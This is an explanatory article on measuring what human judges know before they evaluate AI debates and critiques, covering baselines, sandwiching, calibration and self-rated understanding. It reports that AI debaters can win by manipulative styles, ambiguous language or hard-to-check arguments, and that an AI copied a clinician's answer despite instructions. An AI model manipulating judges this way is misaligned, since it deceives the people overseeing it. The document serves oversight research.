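# Measuring what human judges understand before they evaluate AI debates and critiques

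## What is debate-style oversight, and why measure the judge first?

Debate-style oversight is a way for people to supervise AI systems on questions the people could not answer unaided. In the basic form, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person (the judge) decides which is right. In a related form, the judge reads a single AI answer alongside a critique, an AI-written list of the answer's flaws. Both methods address a weakness in AI training, which relies on human opinions even though people often can't tell whether a capable system's answer is correct.

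The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Developers use many such comparisons to build a reward model, a program that predicts which responses people will like, and then adjust the AI system until its responses score well on it. This is useful for goals that nobody can write down as rules. But the system learns to produce what people approve of, and people sometimes approve of things for bad reasons. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) mentions length, persuasiveness and agreement with the rater's own views as features that can make people prefer a response without making it more accurate.

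A rater who can check the response will catch much of this, but some responses are beyond a rater's ability to check. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Such cases are becoming normal. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal et al., 2026) observes that AI systems now outperform people in areas such as competition mathematics and coding, where the people giving feedback can no longer evaluate whether the output is correct or safe. AI safety research has the same problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that this research involves many tasks with no clear criteria for success, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. If AI agents take over the research, they could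 produce convincing safety assessments that are wrong.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much a person can do. For some tasks, such as labelling a picture, a person can show the AI what to do. For others, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, the person can't perform the task but can recognise success. On harder tasks, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for the person to notice without a critique that points it out. The critique may also have flaws that need pointing out, and so on without end. The paper proposes letting two AI systems carry on this exchange until they reach a point simple enough for the person to judge.

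### A debate from question to verdict

In a debate, both AI systems see the question, and each states an answer. They take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit. The judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner. One side's win is the other side's loss, so during training each system learns whatever makes judges choose it.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on vacation. One system, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. The judge thinks Bali sounds warmer and leans towards Bob. Alice then objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which puts Alaska ahead. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, the judge picks Bali and Bob wins.

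The judge in this story has changed sides twice and would have given a different verdict if the debate had stopped one statement earlier. The judge also never heard about the flight, the price or the weather in January. The hope is that these omissions don't matter, because a skilled opponent would have raised the most damaging objection available, so one line of argument is evidence about all the others. That hope depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

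A mathematical example suggests how large a claim a judge could check this way. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, far too many for the judge to count. She must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one of the halves must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob again names the false part, and after a modest number of rounds they are arguing about a single number. To find out who lied, the judge only has to do some addition and test whether that number is prime.

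In complexity theory, a judge with limited computing time who checks answers directly can handle problems in the class NP. With perfectly played debates, the same judge can handle PSPACE, which most theorists believe is far larger. Irving and colleagues present this only as an analogy. The judge in the proof is an algorithm that never errs on the last step, and experiments are needed to show whether people come close enough to that.

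Experimenters commonly compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer, the judge can question it, and nobody argues for the other side. They usually assign the consultant the correct answer half the time, so a judge who believes every consultant will score 50%. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, use consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary RLHF and credit the design to Michael and colleagues (2023).

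### What a correct verdict leaves open

Suppose that 100 people judge a debate and 70 of them pick the right answer. Did the debate work?

That number alone doesn't show whether the debate helped. If 50 of the 100 would have picked the right answer without the debate, it raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. If 70 would have been right anyway, it had no net effect. If 80 would have been right, it did harm, leaving ten fewer people with the right answer. The experimenter records 70% in all three cases, and each looks like a success when compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

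The source of the judges' 70% accuracy matters because debate is meant to help with questions that judges can't answer on their own. A developer who wants good training data could reasonably ignore the source for the questions in the experiment. But if the judges already knew those answers, they won't have such knowledge to rely on when a question is really hard, and the experiment gives no reason to expect the debate to supply it. This is the attribution problem. As Carro and colleagues point out, an experimenter who doesn't know what judges believed beforehand cannot separate the effect of the debate from what the judges already knew. The remedy is to measure baseline accuracy, either from the same judges before they see any argument (their pre-debate judgment) or from people who receive no help at all.

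The first debate experiment included a baseline for its judge. Irving and colleagues used a small image classifier as the judge and showed it only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With randomly chosen pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 74.4% of the time, and 88.9% if the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance. Without the 59.4% baseline, a reader couldn't tell whether any six pixels would have been enough for the judge to do that well.

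People are harder to study than classifiers because they differ in what they know. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer difficult multiple-choice questions both alone and with an AI chat assistant. Five people worked on specialised exam questions. Four of them scored 57% alone and the fifth scored 84%. In another group of five, who answered questions about long stories under time pressure, one person scored 89% alone and the rest scored 49%. Both high scorers also beat the AI model's best result. The researchers left them out of the analysis because the experiment was about people who lack the AI's knowledge. If the researchers had recorded only the scores with the assistant, these two could easily have looked like the people it helped most.

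### Sandwiching, and questions with known answers

All of this assumes that somebody knows the right answer. But in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) point out that debate is meant for problems with no other source of truth, since developers would train directly on such a source if they had one. Without one, they can't tell whether a debate reached the correct answer. Irving and Askell therefore propose starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not, and using those answers as the ground truth.

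This arrangement is usually called "sandwiching", a name Ajeya Cotra gave it in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Cotra used health advice as an example. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, had been trained on a great deal of writing about illness and could potentially give better advice than strangers on the internet, but it had no particular tendency to give the best advice it could. Cotra proposed to place a model between people who are less capable than it at a task and people who are more capable, and then to look for ways to help the less capable group reach the more capable group's judgments.

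Bowman and colleagues turned this into an experimental design. Non-experts work with a capable but unreliable AI system, without any help from experts, including anything the experts have written. The non-experts decide when they trust the result. The experts then evaluate how well the non-experts did, and have no other role. This puts the non-experts in the position everyone may be in with future systems, except that here someone can catch their mistakes. In practice, an answer key often replaces the experts, as it did in Bowman and colleagues' own experiment. A time limit can also turn competent people into non-experts. For the experiment's story questions, participants had five minutes with texts of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read.

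Suitable questions are hard to find. Irving and Askell want the false answer to be plausible, because otherwise honesty wins for uninteresting reasons. The debaters must know more than the judge, but the judge still has to be able to check something. For example, two debaters who have seen a coin land cannot usefully argue about it before a judge who hasn't. The judge also shouldn't know the answer at the outset. Whether that condition is met depends on the judges as much as on the question, as Bowman and colleagues' two high scorers show, so an experimenter has to test it each time.

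A deeper worry about sandwiching is that eventually no expert will be more capable than the AI, so nobody can form the top layer. Cotra answers that a technique that works in several fields, and for people at several levels of ability, would probably keep working when the AI moves slightly past the best experts. That is a reasonable bet, but sandwiching experiments cannot confirm it.

### Where the concern about judges comes from

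Irving and colleagues raised the problem of judges' prior beliefs when they proposed debate in 2018. They asked what happens if Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already believes. Bob may have a good refutation, but it may rest on premises that the judge rejects. Psychologists use the term belief bias for the tendency to judge an argument by one's prior beliefs instead of its logic. The paper suggests remedies including majority votes, training for judges, and finding out which questions people cannot judge.

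A year later, Irving and Askell made the judge their main subject. They described debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to adjust once the bias is exposed could reach better verdicts with a debate than without one, but a judge who gladly accepts whatever confirms the bias could do worse, since the debaters will learn to supply it. They suspected that debate works only above some threshold of judge ability, but said this was an intuition. Language models could not yet hold a real debate, so Irving and Askell asked social scientists to run experiments in which people played all the roles.

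The same concern applies now that AI systems can play the debaters. Liu and colleagues had 369 people each judge one AI-written debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as padding its speeches or filling them with jargon. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulative side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers had kept only manipulations that swayed at least one AI judge in a trial run, so the figure shows what selected tricks can do but gives little indication of how often debaters would find them. Still, training a system to win debates could lead it to use such tricks, a failure known as judge hacking.

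UK AISI's agenda discusses the general problem under the heading of systematic human error. It assumes that the model is more expert than its raters and that someone could, in principle, establish the quality of its outputs. Its questions about how to make the raters' judgments a better training signal include whether developers should give more weight to confident raters, whether it helps if raters discuss a case first or take more time, and whether people with an AI assistant ignore it or follow it slavishly. A companion part of the agenda calls for testing oversight methods on human participants. Earlier human studies at OpenAI revealed flaws in debate this way, finding that dishonest debaters could win through ambiguous language or through long arguments whose errors were very hard to find.

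Systematic errors are a greater worry than random ones because adding judges doesn't correct a mistake they all share, whereas it does help when they err at random. In a post on this weakness of debate, UK AISI researchers consider the assumption that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, without anyone knowing which ones. Even a tiny ε offers less protection than it seems to, because its value depends on which questions you count. People might err on only 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but trained debaters could steer nearly every dispute into that 1%. A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε for questions that have no answer key. The reply was that bigger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes provide a better answer to compare with, which helps for only some questions.

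Human judgments enter at every stage of making an AI system safe, from selecting the training data to monitoring the finished system. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) call these judgments "strikingly under-examined". The bottlenecks they identify include biased judgment, limited attention and the difficulty of verifying work that requires expertise the supervisor lacks.

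A judge can also fail by misreading the question. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate at OpenAI about whether two classes of computational problems are probably equal. The layperson judging it misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, and so never corrected an easily fixed mistake. For their next debate, on quantum computers, they let a judge ask questions throughout and then gave the transcript to several other people, all of whom identified the honest debater. The form for these readers included questions about their confidence before reading the debate and at the end, but only one about which debater they believed.

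## What does it mean for a judge to understand a question, and how can it be tested?

The layperson who misread the question in OpenAI's informal debate may have been capable of following an argument. Other judges read the question correctly but pick the wrong debater because they know nothing about the subject or have believed the wrong answer for years. An experimenter who records only verdicts can't tell these judges apart, but rewording the question would help only the one who misread it.

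"Understanding" therefore covers several things that an experimenter has to measure separately: whether the judge grasps the task, knows the topic, believes the right answer, feels confident in that belief, and can give reasons for it.

The dataset from Carro and colleagues covers ten scientific and technological developments that few members of the public know well, including supersonic aircraft. In one question, judges choose between two statements about US policy in the 1970s. The true statement is that the policy constrained an existing market for supersonic flight, and the false one is that it focused on exploratory research. The table shows how an experimenter could test each part of a judge's understanding of this question. Carro and colleagues used a forced choice and a confidence rating, and the other entries are illustrations.

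| What a judge may have or lack | Instrument | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp of the task | Comprehension check | Are you choosing the true statement or the better-argued one? |
| Knowledge of the topic | Topic quiz | Which airlines flew Concorde? |
| Belief about the answer | Forced choice | Did the policy constrain an existing market or focus on exploratory research? |
| Confidence in that belief | Probability slider | How likely is it that the statement you chose is true? |
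| Ability to give reasons | Written explanation | What makes you think so? |

### What each instrument detects and misses

A comprehension check catches people who have misunderstood the instructions, such as those who think they should reward the better speaker. A check that is too easy fails, because a judge can repeat the rules of a debate correctly and still take a key word in the wrong sense. This happens as readily with everyday words as with technical ones. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio waves work. A stricter check would require the judge to say what would follow if each answer were true.

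A topic quiz shows whether the judge has enough background to follow the arguments. But it can easily fail to test knowledge of the fact in dispute, since someone who knows every airline that flew Concorde may know nothing about American policy. The quiz can also reveal information, as when a judge who thought supersonic airliners never existed learns otherwise from a question about who flew them.

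A person can also know what experts believe about a topic without agreeing with them. *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change*, an international survey, asked people which of three explanations is most widely accepted within the scientific community. Someone who rejects the scientific view of climate change could answer correctly. This kind of question would be a poor measure of a judge's starting point in a debate experiment, because judges decide by what they think is true.

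The forced choice measures that belief directly. The judge has to pick one of the two statements and can't answer "it depends", but the choice doesn't show whether the judge was guessing or firmly convinced. Asking only about general beliefs can't replace this measure. Carro and colleagues wrote their statements so that a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed, makes the false specific statement more attractive. This makes a wrong answer more likely but not certain, so they also asked about the specific statements. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) divided its judges into mainstream and sceptical groups by their beliefs about COVID-19, and also measured their accuracy on factual claims before and after the debate.

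A confidence rating can distinguish a guess from a firm belief if the numbers have a fixed meaning. Carro and colleagues used a scale from 0 (not at all confident) to 100 (extremely confident). A judge who is guessing between two statements has a 50% chance of being right, but would reasonably enter 0 on this scale. Another judge's 70 might mean "fairly sure" or "70% likely". Such ratings are good enough for ranking answers from less to more confident, but checking whether people are *too* confident requires probabilities. On a two-choice question, the probability that the chosen statement is true should run from 50% to 100%, since anyone who puts it lower should have chosen the other statement.

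Asking judges to write explanations can expose those who have the right answer for a bad reason, or for no reason. But it also penalises people who write badly, and someone has to grade the explanations. Letting people choose among ready-made explanations takes less work. Liu, Lee and Linn (2011) gave 794 middle-school pupils ordinary multiple-choice science questions, and after each one asked them either to write an explanation or to choose one. Choosing an explanation was harder than answering most of the ordinary questions but easier than writing one, so some pupils could evidently recognise a good explanation without being able to produce one. Whether that counts as understanding depends on what the experimenter needs. A debate judge mostly has to recognise good reasons, since the debaters produce them.

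### How many people know the answer, and how many are guessing?

Suppose that 60% of judges choose the true statement before the debate. It is tempting to say that most of them know the answer. But people who have no idea will still be right half the time on a two-choice question. If a share *k* of the judges know the answer and everybody else guesses, then

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 2,

which rearranges to

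known share = 2 × accuracy − 1.

If judges answer a two-option question with 60% accuracy, 20% of them know the answer. Out of 100 judges, those 20 answer correctly, and so do 40 of the 80 who guess, which makes 60 correct answers.

This correction for guessing rests on a strong assumption: everyone who doesn't know the answer is equally likely to pick either statement. Two things commonly break it. The true statement may sound more plausible or more carefully worded, in which case ignorant judges will pick it more than half the time and the formula will exaggerate how many know. Or some judges may hold a false belief and choose the wrong statement on purpose. If *m* is the share of these misinformed judges and only the remainder guess, the formula becomes

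known share − misinformed share = 2 × accuracy − 1.

If some judges may be misinformed, 60% accuracy fits many different groups. Perhaps 20% know the answer and the rest guess, or 50% know it, 30% are misinformed and 20% guess. The simple formula gives only the smallest share of judges who could know the answer. The difference matters for a debate, which in the second group would also have to correct the 30% of judges who are misinformed.

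The extended formula also explains scores below 50%. Ignorance alone can lower accuracy only to 50%, because a person with no information cannot reliably avoid the right answer. To do reliably worse than chance, people need misleading information. If they get the same questions wrong, they probably share a misconception.

Carro and colleagues' judges may be an example. In the main debate experiment, only 41.3% chose the true statement beforehand. The simple formula would put the share who knew the answer at −17.4%, which is impossible. If the formula also includes misinformed judges, the result means that they outnumbered the judges who knew the answer by 17.4 percentage points. One would expect this from statements written to appeal to people with a mistaken picture of the topic.

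However, a small group can also score below 50% by chance. The reported percentages are consistent with 38 correct answers among 92 judges, and if 92 judges guessed at random, 38 or fewer would be right about 6% of the time. Two other groups in the same study started at 50.6% and 51.3%. A shared misconception could plausibly explain the 41.3%, but the score is weak evidence for it.

Averages over many questions can also hide misconceptions. If 80% of judges are right on half the questions and 20% are right on the other half, the average is 50%, the same as guessing would produce. An experimenter can detect this only by looking at each question separately, which requires many judges per question.

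### Calibration and the Brier score

The correction for guessing estimates how many judges know the answer but doesn't identify them. Judges' stated probabilities can help identify them if those probabilities are reliable, which is usually tested by checking calibration. People are well calibrated if about 70% of the answers they gave a 70% chance of being right are right, and the same holds at other levels of confidence.

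The Brier score reflects both calibration and how much people know. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the answer was right, 0 if wrong). A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The table compares four imaginary judges who each answer ten questions and get seven right.

| Judge | Stated confidence | Right answers | Calibrated? | Brier score |
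|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% on all ten | 7 of 10 | Yes | 0.21 |
| Ben | 100% on all ten | 7 of 10 | No, overconfident | 0.30 |
| Cleo | 50% on all ten | 7 of 10 | No, underconfident | 0.25 |
| Dev | 100% on four, 50% on six | 4 of 4, and 3 of 6 | Yes | 0.15 |

Ana's seven right answers each add 0.3² = 0.09 to her total, and her three wrong answers each add 0.7² = 0.49. That makes 2.1, or 0.21 per question. Ben is right as often as Ana, but his three confident mistakes each add a full point, and he would have scored better by admitting total ignorance.

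Ana and Dev are both perfectly calibrated, but Dev is the more useful judge because his confidence separates the four answers he knows from the six he is guessing. Ana's 70% confidence is accurate on average but doesn't show which three answers are wrong. Calibration alone is therefore a poor measure of understanding, since anyone who roughly knows their own success rate can be calibrated by repeating it every time.

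If an experimenter pays judges for good probabilities, judges should expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe, and some natural payment rules fail to ensure this. Suppose the penalty is the distance, without squaring, between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Ana believes her answer has a 70% chance of being right. If she says so, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If she claims to be certain, it is only 0.30. She therefore does better by exaggerating, and the experimenter will record a great deal of overconfidence that judges don't feel.

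Squaring removes the temptation. Ana now expects to lose 0.21 if she says 70%, and 0.30 if she claims certainty. In general, if a judge believes that the probability is *p* and reports *r*, the expected Brier penalty is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

The judge has no control over *p*(1 − *p*), and the other term is smallest when *r* equals *p*. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. The way prizes are awarded can still weaken the incentive to report *p*. If only the best scorer wins a prize, a judge may do better by reporting an extreme value, because a mediocre score and a terrible one both win nothing.

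Each human judge in Carro and colleagues' experiments evaluated a single debate, which keeps one debate from influencing the verdict on another. But one answer is not enough to tell whether a particular person is calibrated. The experimenter can only pool answers from many people, and one person's overconfidence may then cancel out another's underconfidence.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

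People are bad at judging how well they understand a topic, especially when it concerns how something works. Asking judges to rate their own understanding is therefore unreliable, although it would take much less effort than testing them. For example, when asked to draw a bicycle, many adults who can ride one loop the chain around both wheels, which would make the bicycle impossible to steer.

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in a 2002 paper, *The misunderstood limits of folk science*. They taught participants to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, using a crossbow to illustrate shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items and rated their understanding of those four again. Then they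 answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves once more.

Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. The initial study had only 16 participants, all Yale students, but later studies have found the same drop many times. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, cite a moderate effect of 0.49 standard deviations, calculated from two of Rozenblit and Keil's follow-up studies. The drop was smaller or absent for facts such as capital cities, the plots of films, and procedures such as how to cook pasta. A person who tries to recall the capital of Australia notices at once whether a name comes to mind, but may not notice a missing step in their account of how a zipper works until someone asks for all the steps.

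Part of the illusion seems to come from the wording of the question. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) notes that Rozenblit and Keil asked people how well they "understand" a device, then had them explain its mechanism. Someone could honestly claim to understand a zipper because they know what it does and how to use it. In the 2011 study, 83 undergraduates rated a list of devices and then explained two of them, a zipper and a manual air pump. Some received the original instructions, and others were asked to rate their understanding of the physical and mechanical workings specifically. With the specific wording, the drop in ratings after explaining was considerably smaller for the zipper and disappeared for the air pump.

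Some apparent overconfidence therefore comes from people misunderstanding the task, and designers of debate experiments can easily reduce it by asking a clearer question. For example, "How well could you explain why the United States restricted supersonic flights?" is harder to misread than "How well do you understand supersonic aviation?", which may lead people to think of Concorde.

Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, considers the objection that ratings might fall because of regression to the mean. When people repeat their ratings, extreme ones tend to move towards the average because some of them were mistakes. This could lower the ratings of people who began with very high ones. But it should also raise very low ratings, so it doesn't easily explain a fall in a whole group's average when the experimenter didn't choose the items for their high ratings.

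After explaining some devices, people in Wilson's experiments lowered their ratings for those devices, and lowered their ratings for devices they had not explained even more. Some of this drop lasted a week. Experimenters who want both confidence ratings and written explanations should therefore collect the ratings first, because explaining one question will lower confidence on the others. Explaining could also affect the debate itself, as Humiston found with political policies in *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion*.

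### Does AI help inflate people's view of their own understanding?

One popular theory of the illusion is that people don't separate what they know from what others know. In an experiment Wilson describes, participants claimed to understand made-up phenomena better when told that scientists understood them and that the explanation was easy to find. An AI system that explains anything on request might have a similar effect. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that such illusions will grow as information becomes easier to get.

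The best-known evidence comes from *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024). In two studies, with 246 and 452 participants, people solved logical reasoning problems in the style of the US law school admission test and estimated how many they had got right. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), which reviews the results, reports that people with AI help in the first study scored about 3 points above the norm for the test but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points.

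Normally the weakest performers overestimate themselves most, which is known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. AI help also reduced or eliminated this difference, leaving strong and weak performers similarly overconfident. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* offers an explanation. People working without tools can judge their competence fairly well from the quality of their work. But a novice can produce something that looks like an expert's when an AI system does part of the work, so its quality is no longer a good guide to the novice's own competence.

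These participants estimated their scores, though, which is not quite the same as estimating their understanding. Someone who doubts their own logic might still expect a high score because they trust ChatGPT's too much. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, address understanding more directly. They compared an ordinary AI chat with three modes of a learning tool they had designed after interviewing 16 students. People who used the ordinary chat reported high understanding but learned the least. A mode that gave guided hints produced the most learning. Another mode, called future-self explanations, brought felt and actual understanding closest together but required more mental effort.

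*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites a similar earlier result. Students who had practised with unrestricted access to an AI system did worse in a later exam without it, and did not realise they had done worse.

Together these results are good evidence that people who use AI help can't reliably judge how much they have understood, but weaker evidence that AI causes them to overestimate it. People overestimate themselves without AI as well, and Eleftheriou and colleagues compared AI designs with one another, not with studying unaided. The difference between their designs does suggest that the form of the help matters, and ordinary chat did poorly.

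A debate judge is in much the same position as these users, reading fluent explanations by a system that knows more. If judges feel that they understand supersonic aviation better after a debate, that feeling is poor evidence that they do. Finding out would take something like a transfer question, which only someone who had grasped the point could answer. An experimenter who wants to use self-ratings as a baseline has to collect them before judges read any AI-written text.

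### Can self-rated expertise or a reasoning test replace a question-specific test?

Even before any AI help, self-ratings are an imprecise measure of understanding. In the international survey on climate change and other topics, over 70% of participants said they could explain climate change, and over 70% said the same of healthy nutrition. At least 63% could then identify the correct definition and explanation for nutrition, but only 41% could for climate change. Each question had three options, so guessing would have produced about 33%. An experimenter who relied on the self-ratings would have treated the two topics as equally familiar.

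Judges with formal qualifications may also overestimate their understanding. Gaviria and Corredor describe research in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field, but not how everyday devices work. People may rate themselves partly by what they think they ought to know. In earlier work, Gaviria and Corredor found that people overestimated their understanding more for topics they felt they should understand, although their 2024 experiment with 262 students did not find a direct effect. If expertise does inflate self-ratings, the ratings will be least trustworthy for judges with some real background in the subject, whom experimenters would most like to identify.

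General reasoning tests seem more useful. The most common in this research is the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems whose obvious answers are wrong. People who resist the obvious answers tend to understand scientific concepts better. They also show a smaller illusion of explanatory depth, both in earlier research on commercial products and in Gaviria and Corredor's exploratory analysis of historical topics. A high score is therefore a modest reason to trust someone's rating of their own understanding.

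But a reasoning test doesn't measure what the judge already believes about the question. A careful thinker who once read that supersonic airliners never got past the research stage will choose the false statement, and may defend it well. Researchers can use such a test to check whether two groups of judges are roughly comparable, or to help explain why some people gain more from a debate than others, but not to find out how many judges would have been right without the debate. Bowman and colleagues found their two unusually strong participants by having them answer the same kinds of questions without AI help. The equivalent in most debate experiments is to ask judges for one forced choice and one probability per question before the debate, which takes each judge perhaps half a minute.

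## How is a judge's own view recorded, and does recording it change the verdict?

Asking judges for their view before a debate takes little time, but it may change the verdict they reach afterwards. A judge who has just said that US policy on supersonic flight focused on exploratory research now has an answer to defend, and may find it harder to change their mind than a judge who hasn't said anything. Experimenters can avoid asking beforehand by measuring other people, or the same people on other questions, but then they have to assume that the people or the questions are comparable.

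### The same judge before and after

The simplest design needs one group of judges. Each judge reads the question and the two possible answers, picks one, and says how likely it is to be right. Then the judge reads the debate and answers again.

Because each judge answers both before and after the debate, the experimenter can count how many judges went from wrong to right and how many went from right to wrong. Average accuracy doesn't show this. If it is 60% both times, the debate may have changed nobody's mind, or it may have corrected 20 judges in every 100 and misled another 20.

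The design also needs fewer people, because differences between judges no longer add noise to the comparison. Suppose a debate moves 20% of judges from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong, so that accuracy rises from 60% to 70%. An experimenter would need about 230 judges, each answering one question twice, to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level. If one group answered unaided and another answered after the debate, the experimenter would need about 710 judges in total.

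The drawback of comparing a judge's answers before and after a debate is that anything else that affects the second answer gets counted as an effect of the debate. Judges have had longer to think, and on seeing the question again they may notice a word they missed. Some will take the second request as a hint that their first answer was wrong. Judges may also stay too close to their first answer, either through anchoring on it or because they want to look consistent.

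### A probability after every turn

In a more detailed version, judges report their view throughout the debate. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used this version in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* with 19 people at New York University, who took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve of them were undergraduates from the debate team. The questions were about science-fiction stories that only the debaters had read.

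The judge first gave a probability for each of the two answers, before seeing any arguments. Both debaters then submitted opening statements at the same time. After that, the judge and the debaters took turns, and at every turn the judge could ask questions and had to give new probabilities. The debaters could support their claims with short quotations from the story, and the software marked these quotations as genuine. The judge decided when to end the debate.

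The judge's score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. One who continues twice and ends at 90% on the correct answer scores about −0.25, and one who ends at 1% after the same number of rounds scores about −6.7. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule. The charge of 0.05 stops judges from continuing until the debaters have quoted the whole story. A judge who is at 80% on the correct answer has to reach about 83% to earn back the cost of one more round.

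Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Their recorded probabilities also show how quickly they learned, which Michael and colleagues measured in bits. Moving from 50% to 100% on the correct answer is one bit. Judges gained an average of 0.09 bits per round in debates between people and 0.01 in consultancies with people. They learned so slowly in consultancies that the average judge would have scored better by answering 50% at the start and stopping there.

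The same record helped explain wrong verdicts. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after a single round. In another 8%, they had stopped immediately after changing sides, so the debaters could not respond to their new reasoning. The first and last answers alone would have shown that these judges were wrong, but not that another round might have corrected them.

Asking at every turn slows the debate, and each new probability is another commitment the judge may want to stand by. The debaters in this experiment could also see the probabilities. That helps an honest debater notice a misunderstanding, which would have been useful to the layperson in OpenAI's informal debate. But it also helps a dishonest debater learn which arguments are persuading the judge.

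A recorded view can influence an AI system that sees it. In Everett, Bunning and colleagues' *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, an AI system gave its diagnosis either before or after a clinician did. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, the system often copied the clinician when it went second, despite instructions to reason independently. In a sample of 58 cases, its answers included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it went second and 3% when it went first. Experimenters who want the pre-debate judgment only as a measurement should therefore hide it from the debaters.

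### A separate unaided baseline

Experimenters can also get the baseline from a separate group. In the standard form, they randomly assign some people to read the debate and others to answer from the question and the options alone. When the judge is an AI model, researchers often call this unaided condition "direct question answering". Because the people who read the debate haven't answered beforehand, an early answer can't affect their verdict. But the experimenter learns only the debate's average effect, not which judges it persuaded.

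Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but they may not stay similar. Reading a debate takes much longer than answering one question, so more people will drop out of the debate group. If impatient judges leave that group but stay in the other, part of the debate group's apparent gain comes from losing careless judges.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a variant with separate questions instead of separate people. They kept Michael and colleagues' hidden-story arrangement but replaced the human debaters with AI models. In the main test, two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers kept the one that a second model rated most persuasive. The 21 human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies.

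People remember stories, so the researchers couldn't ask a judge about the same story twice. Three weeks after starting the main 47-question test, they gave the judges 24 new questions with no debate to read. Of their 480 unaided judgments, 60% were correct.

The 28-point difference between 60% and 88% therefore combines the effect of debate with any difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions. Difficulty probably doesn't explain most of it. Earlier rounds of testing each used a new batch of questions, and accuracy after debates without judge questions stayed between 86% and 92%, even though the researchers were also changing the models and prompts. The 60% baseline is less certain because it comes from only 24 questions. If the wording gave away the answers to five of them and judges guessed the rest, they would score 60%.

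AI judges don't remember earlier sessions, so they could answer the same questions with and without a debate. Their accuracy rose from 48% without a debate to 76% with one. Khan and colleagues also gave AI judges the full story to find out the best a judge could do, and those judges scored 92.5%.

The human baseline of 60% also matters for the earlier experiment. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge's first probability was between 45% and 55%. People who say "50%" may still do better than chance when they have to choose, because one answer sounds slightly more like the plot of a story. If these judges would also have scored 60% unaided, they gained 24 points, rather than the 34 points implied by a 50% baseline. An experimenter can avoid this uncertainty by asking for a forced choice as well as a probability.

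Khan and colleagues had a different problem with probabilities. During training, they showed judges a score from a proper scoring rule, which should have encouraged honest probabilities. Such a rule evidently works only if judges understand that it rewards honesty, and many thought they would maximise their score by being as confident as possible every time. The researchers removed the score, told judges to aim for good calibration, and had them practise with an online calibration game for an hour or two.

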